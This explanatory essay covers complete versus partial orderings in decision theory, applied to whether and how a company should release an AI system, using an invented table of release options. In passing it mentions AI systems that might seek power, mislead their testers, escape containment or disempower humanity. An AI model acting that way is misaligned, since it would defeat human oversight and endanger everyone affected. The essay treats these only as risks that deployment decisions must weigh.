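# Partial versus complete orderings of outcomes in decisions about AI deployment

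## Rankings, scales and what a release decision compares

In decision theory, an ordering ranks options or outcomes from worse to better. In a complete ordering, at least one of any two options is at least as good as the other. A partial ordering may include pairs in which neither option is at least as good as the other. The difference matters in deciding what to do with a powerful AI system, because that decision involves comparing outcomes as different as a cheaper medicine and the permanent loss of human control over the world. Many economists and AI researchers would put both on one numerical scale. Their critics doubt that such a scale exists or that catastrophe belongs on it.

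### The decision and the people who make it

A release decision is about whether to make a trained system available, to whom, and with what safeguards, while a scaling decision is about whether to train a more capable one. A company can hold a system back and still train its successor, or sell the system and not train a successor, so the two decisions need to be made separately even when the same people make both.

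*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether AI systems might permanently disempower humanity, gives one of the fuller accounts of the release decision. He uses "deployment" for the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains influence in the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. He treats this as a single moment but grants that it is often a process. GPT-3, an early language model, for example, went first to a limited group and later to others through an interface that the laboratory still controlled. He also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of the environment meant to contain it, so keeping a system in the laboratory also carries risk.

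In Carlsmith's account, the people deciding whether to deploy an AI system may work in a laboratory, a company or a government, and their alternatives include further tests, retraining and scrapping the project. Their decision depends on what they believe about the system, above all whether it would seek power in unintended ways, and on what they think is at stake. Their beliefs about the system depend on how much effort they put into testing, how good their tools are, and whether the system misleads them. Carlsmith's reasons for deployment are profit, power for the company or the country, cures for diseases, prestige, the thrill of discovery, and the wish to keep up with a competitor or get ahead of one. The reasons against it are product failures, legal trouble, damage to reputation, fear for oneself and one's family, and concern for everyone else.

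He then draws a diagram in which the probabilities determine how much weight each set of costs and benefits gets. These combine in a single box, the overall expected value of deployment, which the deciders compare with that of the alternatives. In a footnote he calls this a toy model, since real deciders need not calculate this way. That caveat covers how people reason, but not whether cures, prestige, quarterly profit and the disempowerment of humanity can be added together at all, even by someone willing to do the arithmetic.

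How a release ranks also depends on whose losses are counted. Carlsmith compares the risks of deployment to carbon emissions because the company collects the profit while most of the harm would fall on people who had no say. A single release may add very little risk, but many such releases by many companies may add a great deal. If a competitor is about to release something similar, holding back reduces risk by less than it otherwise would, and effort spent on safety slows the company's own progress toward more capable systems. A company and a government could therefore agree on every fact and each have a complete ordering, yet still rank the same release differently.

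### Four options

A small example makes the comparisons easier to follow. It is invented, and its figures describe no real system.

| Option | What the company does | Benefit | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broad release now | 100 | 0.5% |
| A-minus | The same release a month late, with no added safeguards | 98 | 0.5% |
| B | Restricted release | 60 | 0.1% |
| C | Holding the system back | 0 | 0.02% |

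The benefit column is in arbitrary units and averages over ordinary outcomes. It leaves out the harm of a catastrophe, which only the last column reflects. Holding the system back still carries a small probability of catastrophe because thieves might copy the system or it might escape from its test environment.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A dominates A-minus because it has the same risk and two more units of benefit. This is the only one of the table's six pairs that dominance settles. In the other five, the option with more benefit also carries more risk. For example, A offers 40 more units of benefit than B but adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, and B offers 60 more units than C but adds 0.08 points. Ranking any of these five pairs requires a view about how benefit and catastrophe compare.

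An option is maximal if no available option ranks above it. By dominance alone, A, B and C are all maximal and only A-minus is ruled out. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes a maximal option from an optimal one, which is at least as good as every other, and argues that sound reasoning may identify maximal options without finding an optimal one. In his example, a man called Ashraf can prevent only one of two terrorist acts: the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, or the murder of a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf may reason as far as anyone can and still find neither choice at least as good as the other. He can then reasonably make either choice, but not a third that is worse than both.

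### Better, tied or unranked

The definitions all use one relation, X ≽ Y, which means "X is at least as good as Y". X is better than Y if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. The two are tied, or equally good, if both hold, and unranked if neither holds. A ranking is complete if it leaves no pair unranked. It is transitive if X ≽ Z holds whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z do. Mathematicians call a transitive ranking a preorder if every option is at least as good as itself, and a partial order if, in addition, no two different options tie. Outside mathematics, "partial ordering" often covers both.

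Being unranked is different from being about equal, and the table includes the late release, A-minus, to show the difference. If A and B were exactly tied, then by transitivity B would have to be better than A-minus, even though A-minus is only two units worse than A. If A and B are unranked, B need not be better than A-minus. A board that cannot rank a broad release against a restricted one will probably still be unable to rank them if the broad release is delayed by a month for no benefit.

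Options can be ranked even when the values they bear have no common unit. Such values are incommensurable, and Sen thinks people make far too much of this. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, though no unit measures both. Likewise, one of A and C might be plainly better than the other, even though nobody can state the value of human survival in dollars. For Sen, a gap in the ranking arises when reasoned valuation puts neither option above the other.

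Gaps in a ranking differ in whether they can be closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* distinguishes incompleteness with exactly one resolution, which more knowledge or reflection would uncover, from incompleteness with several possible resolutions and incompleteness with none. An example it gives of the last kind is the comparison between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Sen similarly distinguishes tentative from assertive incompleteness. If a board deciding on a release cannot rank A against B because it does not know how well the safeguards work, further testing is worthwhile. If it knows the probabilities and still cannot rank the two, more testing will not help, and delay only turns A into A-minus.

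People may have to choose before their judgement is complete, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability". An actual release is therefore weak evidence about the ranking behind it. An old tradition in economics defines preference as whatever people choose. On that definition, a company's preference between releasing and holding is automatically complete, since it must do one or the other. But most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), understand preference as a judgement that explains choice. On their reading, a company can release a system without having judged release to be at least as good as holding.

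### What the numbers have to mean

A ranking need not involve numbers, and any numbers it does use may carry more or less information. Ordinal numbers give only the order, so any relabelling that preserves the order is as good as the original. This makes averages of ordinal numbers meaningless, as an example from the same encyclopedia entry shows. Suppose two gambles each have two equally likely outcomes, labelled 2 and 4 in the first gamble and 0 and 5 in the second. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Relabelling the best outcome from 5 to 10 preserves the order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

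On a cardinal scale, differences between values are also meaningful, and so are averages. The usual way to build one uses lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can offer them a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjust the odds until they are indifferent. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but Bangkok's position relative to the other two cities is the same whichever zero and unit we choose. The expected utility of any lottery is then the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

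Every option in the table is a lottery in this sense, with catastrophe as one of the possible outcomes. To give option A an expected utility, we would have to put catastrophe on the same scale as the benefits by asking what chance of catastrophe someone would accept for a given gain. The disagreement is about whether that question always has exactly one answer.

### Two questions and four combinations

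People who say that nobody can put a price on human extinction may mean that extinction and ordinary benefits can't be compared, so that in some cases neither option is better. Or they may mean that extinction is so much worse that avoiding it always comes first. Both views reject the single scale, but they permit different choices. If A and C are unranked, choosing A is not wrong under the ranking. If avoiding catastrophe comes first, C is better than A, and a company that chooses A has chosen wrongly.

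So there are two separate questions: whether the ranking is complete, and whether catastrophe may trade against benefit. The answers combine in four ways.

| | Every pair ranked | Some pairs unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe may trade against benefit | One cardinal scale with one exchange rate | A range of exchange rates |
| Catastrophe may not trade against benefit | Strict priority, complete | Strict priority with gaps |

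The exchange rate, k, is the number of units of benefit that weigh as much as one catastrophe. A single value of k gives each of the four options one score, so all four can be ranked. A ranks first if k is low, B if it is moderate, and C if it is high. Carlsmith's diagram presupposes this kind of ordering.

A board may accept that benefits can make up for some risk but be unable to defend any single rate k over all others. It then uses a range of rates and ranks one option above another only if that option comes out ahead at every rate in the range. A ranks above A-minus whatever the range, since both carry the same risk. How many of the other pairs remain unranked depends on the width of the range.

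Strict priority, which philosophers also call lexical priority, is the rule that no amount of a lower good makes up for any loss of a higher one. It works like dictionary order, where the second letter counts only if the first is the same. Applied to the probability of catastrophe, it ranks every option in the table, with C first, then B, A and A-minus, and benefit decides only between the last two. The rule is extreme, since C would still rank above A if C's risk were 0.499 per cent and A's benefit were a million. A risk ceiling, which sets a maximum probability of catastrophe regardless of benefit, is a milder relative. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent a strict-priority ranking of bundles of goods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* point out. The four options here can still be numbered 1 to 4, but those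 numbers are ordinal and do not support averages, so a complete ordering is not enough for a single cardinal scale.

The remaining combination, in which avoiding catastrophe takes strict priority over any benefit but different kinds of catastrophe are not fully ranked, gets less attention than it should. For example, a board might refuse to trade either a pandemic or a loss of control against any benefit, yet have no ranking between a safeguard that makes the pandemic less likely and one that makes the loss of control less likely.

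AI researchers have drawn the same distinction. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an AI assistant that has to learn what a person wants, and they depart from the standard scale in two ways, for different reasons. They drop completeness because of how developers collect data. A human judge must pick one of two answers from a language model, even if the two are incomparable to her. She may pick differently on another day, and a system that assumes a complete ranking will treat the inconsistency as a mistake. They drop the Archimedean property, roughly the assumption that no value is infinitely larger than another, so that an instruction to shut down can have lexical priority over the assistant's task. Either change can be made without the other. Their results are about assistants in a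 formal game, so they do not settle how a board should rank A against C, but they do show that the two questions are separate in mathematics as well as in ordinary speech.

### Why one scale is the default

In the nineteenth century, most economists took utility to be an amount of pleasure, and preference followed from it. According to the encyclopedia's history of the concept of preference, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should confine themselves to ranking outcomes. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 brought back cardinal numbers by deriving them from preferences among lotteries, without claiming to measure pleasure. Cost-benefit analysis goes further and converts every aspect of a decision into money so that they can be added up. This method is appealing because it always gives an answer, and anyone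 who disputes the answer can look up which conversion produced it.

AI research adopted the same framework. Cailloux and Destercke (2017) observe in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* that work on the preferences of people and artificial agents often assumes that those preferences are complete and transitive. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward at each step, expressed as a single number, and learns to make the total large. When developers train language models on human judgements, they usually fit a model that gives each answer a single score.

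*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest criticism of this habit. It identifies four assumptions in alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values: that people act roughly as if they maximised a utility function, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that a system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. The first two bear on how to rank releases.

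Their objection to the first is that a single number cannot represent preferential gaps, their name for unranked pairs. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They trace such gaps to incommensurable values. Sen would not accept this step so quickly, because options can sometimes be ranked even when their values share no common unit. But they also claim that in some cases it makes no sense to call either option better, and their argument depends on this claim. They add that even when a ranking is complete, a utility function records that somebody made a trade-off but not the reason for it.

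Against the second assumption, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires complete preferences. The best-known arguments for this requirement are meant to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Following other recent work, they reply that an agent avoids this if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down.

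They propose to model a decision in three stages instead of using the single number. People first evaluate the options separately under each value, then combine the values as far as they can, and then decide using a ranking that may still have gaps. The middle stage could produce a strict priority, or a rule that keeps one value within limits while maximising the others. Carlsmith's diagram shows that stage as a single arrow.

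Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out to review a wide field and say they offer no decisive argument for any one thesis. They grant that reward and utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a bare list of comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. They also think people are usually willing to weigh their values against one another within a particular task, even if they would not do so in general.

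That last concession makes it unclear how far the criticism applies to a release decision, which was not its target. In one way such a decision resembles a particular task. It has a date and a small group of people in charge, who have probably already put figures on the revenue and the legal exposure. But its possible consequences extend to people and values far beyond that group, and there Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would expect people to become unwilling to make trade-offs. It seems quite possible for a board to have a single scale for everything it compares except those wider consequences.

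## Theorems: what a single scale assumes and what a partial ordering leaves

A board can rank its options on a single scale if its preferences satisfy four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. A theory that drops one of the four, completeness, still uses numbers and expected values, but with a set of scales instead of one.

### The four axioms

The axioms concern lotteries, which include all the release options. In the table, p, q and r are lotteries, λ is a probability, and λp + (1 − λ)r is the lottery that gives p with probability λ and r otherwise. The sign ∼ marks a tie.

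| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | p ≽ q or q ≽ p | Of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r | Rankings carry over from one pair to the next |
| Independence | p ≽ q if and only if λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r, for 0 < λ < 1 | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged |
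| Continuity | If p ≽ q ≽ r, then q ∼ λp + (1 − λ)r for some λ from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between |

Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose there is an even chance that a regulator will block whatever release the company plans, leaving the company with option C, holding the system back. Independence requires a board that ranks the restricted release B above the broad release A to keep that ranking when it learns of this risk, because a block would lead to C under either plan.

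If someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point.

The proof builds the function as in the earlier example of the three holiday cities, giving the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. For any outcome x in between, completeness means that the person can compare x with every lottery between the best and the worst, and continuity guarantees that some such lottery is exactly as good as x. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes u(x). Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent lottery between the best and the worst. For example, an even chance of outcomes with values 0.8 and 0.4 becomes a 60 per cent chance of the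 best outcome. We can therefore rank lotteries by their equivalent chances of the best outcome.

In a release decision, the scale sets how much extra probability of catastrophe would exactly cancel one more unit of benefit. With an exchange rate of k, this amount is 1/k. A board with complete preferences has one such amount rather than a range. Continuity makes this amount greater than zero, so some risk is small enough to be worth taking. Strict priority for avoiding catastrophe violates continuity. Independence keeps the amount constant, so a rise in risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent takes exactly as much extra benefit to offset as a rise from 10 to 10.1 per cent.

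### The four options at a single exchange rate

With one exchange rate, each option in the earlier example gets a score:

score = benefit − k × probability of catastrophe

This formula requires slightly stronger assumptions than the axioms do. It requires that benefit is already measured in units of utility, and that a catastrophe is equally bad however much benefit the release would otherwise have brought.

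A and B score the same when 100 − 0.005k = 60 − 0.001k, which puts their crossover at k = 10,000. The same calculation gives about 20,833 for A and C, and 75,000 for B and C. In each pair, the riskier option scores higher below the crossover and lower above it. So A comes first if k is under 10,000, B if k is between 10,000 and 75,000, and C if k is over 75,000. The crossover between A and C affects only second and third place, since B beats both there.

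A board therefore does not need to know the exact value of k. If it is sure that a catastrophe weighs more than 10,000 units of benefit and less than 75,000, it can conclude that B is best.

### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness, meaning that a person can always decide between two alternatives, but conceded that one may doubt this. Without the assumption, they wrote, a theory would need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they thought less satisfactory and did not work out. Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory parallel to theirs without this assumption. One of its theorems was false as first stated, and Aumann added the stronger conditions it needs in a 1964 correction.

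Aumann's approach is to look for a single utility function that agrees with whatever rankings a person has. If the person ranks option p above option q, p must have the higher expected utility, and if the person ranks them equally, their expected utilities must be equal. The reverse need not hold, so p can have the higher expected utility even when the person has no ranking between the two.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recover the whole ranking, gaps included. They keep transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, and they assume that the set of possible prizes is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

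p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. If two functions in the set disagree about a pair, the pair is unranked. The set is unique in much the way that a single utility function is. Adding a constant to a function, rescaling it by a positive number, or including mixtures of functions already in the set makes no difference to the ranking.

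One reason to study such preferences, as they point out in their 2002 draft, is that a decision maker may be several people with different objectives, such as a board. Suppose the board's members agree that k is between 5,000 and 20,000 but cannot agree on a narrower range. Here are the scores at both ends of that range and at a much higher rate.

| Option | k = 5,000 | k = 20,000 | k = 100,000 |
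|---|---|---|---|
| A, broad release | 75 | 0 | −400 |
| A-minus, the same a month late | 73 | −2 | −402 |
| B, restricted release | 55 | 40 | −40 |
| C, holding back | −1 | −4 | −20 |

Each score is linear in k, so an option that beats another at both ends of a range beats it throughout. With k anywhere from 5,000 to 20,000, A and B both beat C, so holding is ruled out. A beats B at the low end but loses to it at the high end, so the two are unranked, as are B and A-minus. If the range runs from 5,000 to 100,000, C beats both A and B at the high end, so A, B and C all remain.

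The example also shows that a single function of Aumann's kind can rank options that the board has not ranked. A rate of 15,000 agrees with every ranking that the narrower range supports, but it gives A 25 points and B 45, so anyone who saw only those scores would conclude that the board preferred B. A rate of 7,000 agrees with the same rankings and puts A first. Dubra and colleagues observe that maximising one such function leads to one maximal option, while the whole set of functions identifies all of them.

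### A set of probability estimates

A board can also be sure of its values but unsure of the facts. Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) drops completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty for this reason. It draws on the economist Frank Knight, who, in Bewley's summary, called a variable risky if people know its probability distribution and uncertain if they do not. In Bewley's theory, a person has one utility function and a set of probability estimates, and one option is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every estimate in the set.

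If k is fixed at 15,000 and the risk of a broad release could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, A's score ranges from 70 down to 10, while B's stays at 45 and C's at −3. A beats C under every estimate. It beats B if its risk is below about 0.37 per cent and loses if the risk is higher, so A and B are unranked, even though everyone on the board is certain how bad a catastrophe would be.

A-minus carries the same risk as A, so its score ranges from 68 to 8. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but A is still better because it scores two points more under each estimate. A board would miss this if it compared only the ranges and not the scores under each estimate.

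*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls a gap of this kind "indecisiveness in beliefs", and one that comes from a range of exchange rates "indecisiveness in tastes". To settle the choice between A and B here, tests would have to show reliably whether A's risk is above or below 0.37 per cent.

Often both ranges are wide. If k runs from 5,000 to 20,000 and A's risk from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, A no longer beats C everywhere, because it scores −20 against C's −4 when k and the risk are both at their highest. Holding is still ruled out, but only because B beats it across both ranges.

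### The same method in climate policy

Elizabeth Baldwin's *Choosing in the Dark* (2018) applies a model with gaps in both tastes and beliefs to climate change. Experts disagree about how much people today should care about the future, inequality and risk, and nobody can give firm probabilities for the damage high temperatures would do. She therefore ranks one policy above another only if it does better under every plausible pairing of tastes and beliefs.

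Baldwin took a standard model of the climate and the economy and varied one assumption, the share of output lost at 4°C of warming. The usual figure was 4.09 per cent, which economists had extrapolated from damage at much lower temperatures. She tried values up to 90 per cent. At high cumulative emissions, she concludes, plausible estimates of the harm from another tonne of carbon dioxide can differ by a factor of more than a hundred, with the higher ones above $500. She argues that the estimate depends heavily on the weight given to the worst damage curves, and that evidence hardly constrains that weight. She does not claim that any one curve is certainly right.

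Baldwin calls a choice "dismal" if plausible evaluations of a small change in policy are both far apart and large. The costs of very deep emissions cuts may be dismal in the same sense. She asks whether some middle level of emissions avoids both problems, and leaves the question open. Option B somewhat resembles such a middle level, since its score varies less across the range of k than A's, and it keeps more of the benefit than C.

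Baldwin calls a policy "justifiable" if it is the best available under at least one plausible pairing of tastes and beliefs. She proves that every policy is either justifiable or worse than some other policy under all of the pairings. The proof assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which holds for a quantity such as total emissions but not for a short list of release plans. Suppose the company adds a fifth option, D, with a benefit of 75 and a risk of 0.3 per cent. With k between 5,000 and 20,000, neither A nor B is better than D at every rate, so D is maximal, but D is not the best option at any rate. A coin toss between A and B would dominate D, with a benefit of 80 at the same risk, but few boards would decide a release by coin toss. D stays on the list if the board keeps every option that no other option beats at all the rates it accepts, but not if it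 keeps only the options that are best at one or more of those rates.

### Choosing among the options that remain

After ruling out the options it can, a board still has to choose among the rest. The most permissive rule allows it to choose any maximal option, which means A or B under the narrow range of exchange rates and A, B or C under the wide one. The rule excludes A-minus in both cases, so it limits the board's choice even when the ranking has large gaps.

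Bewley adds what he calls an inertia assumption: people stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better than it. In the wide range, a company that is holding its system back will keep holding it back, and a company that has already made a broad release will leave it in place, though both have the same values and evidence. In the narrow range, a company that starts from holding may move to A or B, since both are better than C. If it moves to B, B becomes the new status quo, and the company stays at B because A is not better, even though the rule would have let it go straight to A. A company that releases in stages may therefore stop earlier than one that does not, and neither could justify the difference in terms of benefit or risk.

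The rule also requires people to agree on what the status quo is. Some economists have used Bewley's assumption to argue for a weak response to climate change, taking the present economy as the status quo. Baldwin replies that one could equally choose the climate in which human societies developed, and the rule would then demand extreme cuts in emissions. She also sees no reason to accept inertia as a requirement of rationality. A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. A company that releases a new system every few months might regard the next release as business as usual, while its critics would take the status quo to be a world without that system.

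Choosing the best worst case means taking the option whose lowest score in the range is highest. Here the lowest score always comes at the highest exchange rate, so whoever argued for the top of the range effectively decides. The board chooses B if the top is 20,000 and C if it is 100,000.

An option's regret at a given rate is how far its score falls below the best option's score at that rate. Least regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the narrow range, A's largest regret is 40, because at k = 20,000 it scores 0 and B scores 40. B's largest regret is 20, at the other end of the range, and C's is 76, so the board chooses B. In the wide range, A's largest regret rises to 380 while B's is still 20, so the board chooses B again.

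But comparing regrets at different exchange rates requires a common unit, and the theorems do not supply one, because each utility function has its own arbitrary unit. These figures use units of benefit. If we instead measure regret in probability of catastrophe, by dividing each regret by its k, A's largest regret in the narrow range is 0.2 percentage points and B's is 0.4. In the wide range A's is 0.38 and B's is 0.4, so the board chooses A in both. Baldwin meets the same problem in measuring how much one expert would regret following another's advice. She fixes the unit by stipulating that an extra dollar for rich people today has the same value under every set of tastes, because people know that part of the scale best. The main alternative is to make the distance between the worst outcome and the best the same for everyone, but she thinks this depends too much on a worst outcome that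 nobody can assess. Her reasoning favours units of benefit here, which would lead the board to choose B.

| Rule | k from 5,000 to 20,000 | k from 5,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any maximal option | A or B | A, B or C |
| Status quo, starting from C | A or B | C |
| Status quo, starting from B | B | B |
| Status quo, starting from A | A | A |
| Best worst case | B | C |
| Least regret, in units of benefit | B | B |
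| Least regret, in probability of catastrophe | A | A |

The restricted release does well in this table partly because it lies in the middle, and other invented numbers would give a different pattern. But in real decisions too, the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of exchange rate. A board that declines to fix k because any figure would be arbitrary may then decide by a rule that is just as hard to defend.

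### Many people with gaps in their rankings

A release affects many people besides the board, and their rankings may also be incomplete. John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and society ranks x at least as high as y whenever everybody does, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. In *Partial Utilitarianism* (2022), Eric Danan asks what happens to this result when each individual has a set of utility functions instead of one.

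Danan proves that no rule for society can be complete, satisfy independence and meet three further conditions that look modest. The first is that society treats two options as tied if every utility function of every individual rates them equally. The second is that society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals evaluate those two. The third is that society is not indifferent between all options.

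His proof uses two implications of Independence. Society's ranking of x and y depends only on the utility differences between them that individuals consider possible, and a ranking that holds for a wide set of differences also holds for any smaller set inside it. The proof widens the gaps in people's rankings by expanding each person's set until, for each difference in favour of x, it contains an equal one in favour of y. The two options are then in the same position, so a complete social ranking must tie them. When the proof narrows the sets again, the tie remains. Since x and y could be any two options, society would be indifferent between all options.

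Society can avoid this result by giving up completeness. It then ranks x above y only if every weighted sum in a set does, and a larger set leaves more pairs unranked. Or it can give up independence and judge each option by the least favourable of those sums. Danan says that independence makes society's preferences coherent, while completeness lets them guide every decision. To see how the second approach violates independence, suppose one plan gives 10 units to the people of one country and nothing to those of another, and a second plan does the reverse. If all weightings are allowed, the least favourable sum is 0 for both plans, so they tie. But a coin toss between them gives each country an expected 5 units and ranks above both plans, which independence forbids.

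Danan suggests using both methods in turn. Society first looks for agreement among the weighted sums, and applies the cautious rule of judging by the least favourable sum only where the sums disagree. A board could do the same with its exchange rates. In the narrow range, agreement would rule out A-minus and C, and the board would then choose B on the worst case.

### Objectives for AI systems

A scale that includes human extinction has to compare futures with different numbers of people, and philosophers have found this very hard to do consistently. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, including one in which comparisons that each look right form a circle. It starts with a small population of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are just worth living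 does not make things worse. Sharing the welfare equally, at a low level, is at least as good if the added group is large enough. Making everyone a little better off is better still. But it also seems that some small, very happy population is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living, which leads back to the start.

A complete ordering has to reject one of the steps outright, while a partial ordering can leave some of them unranked. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two unranked, because if all the steps but one held, transitivity would rank the remaining pair.

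His second theorem is about a system that assumes one complete ordering is correct and assigns probabilities to the candidates. Every complete ordering violates at least one step of the circle, so the probabilities of violating the n steps add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. In a circle of four, some step has at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated, however much the system learns.

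Eckersley concludes that designers should not give AI systems completely ordered objectives in high-stakes work. The theorems alone do not establish this, since a designer could reject one of their steps, but he thinks doing so would be irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which to reject. He also admits that the largest difficulty with partially ordered objectives is how a system should act when its options are unranked. It might do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, do research to break the tie, or treat the options as equally good, and he considers none of these ideal. Treating the options as equally good replaces gaps in the ordering with ties, and asking a person helps only if that person's ranking has fewer gaps.

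People's answers may also mislead the system that asks, because forced choices between incomparable options can look like mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for a perfectly rational person who makes each choice by weighting two utility functions, with weights that vary slightly from choice to choice. The apparent mistakes increase when the two functions differ more.

The same thing would happen with the exchange rates if a board member drew a rate between 5,000 and 20,000 each time she had to choose, with every rate equally likely. She would choose A over B a third of the time and B over A the rest. She would never choose A-minus over A, or C over A or B. An observer who assumed a single rate would think her erratic about A and B, although her choices always follow her partial ordering. An outsider trying to work out a company's exchange rate from its past releases faces the same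 problem.

Benavoli and colleagues consider an AI assistant that may act at once, do nothing or leave the decision to the person it assists. If the assistant is certain what her utilities are and takes her to be prone to mistakes, it never does best by leaving the decision to her. If she is rational and can report that two options are incomparable, leaving the decision to her is never a dominated choice. They call current alignment methods, which rely on forced choices, "flawed from the start". This seems too strong, because the harmful result requires an assistant with no uncertainty, and a system that fitted a single score to her choices would probably recover something close to her average weighting. But it would lose the information that she had no settled ranking, which the assistant needs before it acts without her.

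### What the theorems leave undecided

These results establish what kind of numbers can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. A board that cannot rank A and B violates completeness, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not apply to it, but the theorem does not show that the board has made a mistake. Dubra and colleagues doubt that completeness is a basic requirement of rationality in the way that transitivity is, and they cite Aumann and Bewley as defenders of the same view. Baldwin goes further, repeating an argument by Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors that beliefs can be coherent without being rational if they have nothing to do with evidence. A board that writes down 0.5 per cent only because the method requires a number has satisfied the axiom without learning anything about the risk.

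The theorems on partial orderings also don't show that anyone ought to have gaps, or how wide the gaps should be. A board whose rates run from 12,000 to 70,000 satisfies the same axioms as one whose rates run from 5,000 to 100,000, but the first must choose B, while the second may choose A, B or C. Showing that either board is wrong, or that both should settle on one rate, takes a further argument about what rationality requires, such as the argument from losing trades.

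## Thought experiments for and against incomplete rankings

The main argument for incomplete rankings is that a small improvement to one of two options can fail to settle the choice between them. The arguments against them use gambles and series of trades in which someone with an incomplete ranking seems to choose badly. Most of these examples apply to the four release options with little change.

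### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a board compares the broad release A with the restricted release B and judges that neither is better. To check whether they are equally good, the board imagines A-plus, a broad release with the same 0.5 per cent risk as A but a benefit of 102 instead of 100. If A and B were equal, A-plus would be better than B because it is better than A, just as B would be better than the late release A-minus because A is. So if the board still judges that A-plus is not better than B, A and B are not equal.

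The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets out the argument in five steps. Applied to the releases, they are:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A-plus is better than A.
3. A-plus is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, either could take the other's place in any comparison. Putting B in A's place in step 2 would make A-plus better than B, which step 3 denies. So A and B are not equally good.
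5. A is therefore not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

The earliest version Chang knows of is Ronald de Sousa's, from 1974. Leonard Savage had used similar premises twenty years earlier to distinguish preference from indifference, but he drew no conclusion about gaps in rankings.

Every step has to compare the releases in the same respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. If the board were comparing them only on public safety and the two extra units were profit, those units would unsurprisingly make no difference.

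The improvement also has to be large enough to notice, and with a wide gap it can be very large. For the board whose exchange rates run from 5,000 to 20,000, A and B stay unranked for any benefit of A between 80 and 140, because A's benefit must reach 140 before A does at least as well as B at every rate. With a single rate of 10,000, A and B tie at a benefit of 100, and one more unit of benefit settles the choice in A's favor.

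Steps 4 and 5 are hard to fault, so critics usually question steps 1 and 3. A board that judges neither release better may simply not know which one is better.

### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

If ignorance is the explanation, A and B have a true order that the board has not discovered. Chang replies that people are the final authority on some questions, so no missing fact would settle them. Someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie may find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier after adding whipped cream to the pie. A patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache is likewise the authority on which is worse to bear.

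She adds that choosing well requires practical certainty, which is less than knowledge, and that people can be practically certain that neither of two options is better. Practical certainty requires more confidence when the stakes are higher. For example, we need to be surer that we have not left a baby in a parked car than that we have turned off the kitchen lights.

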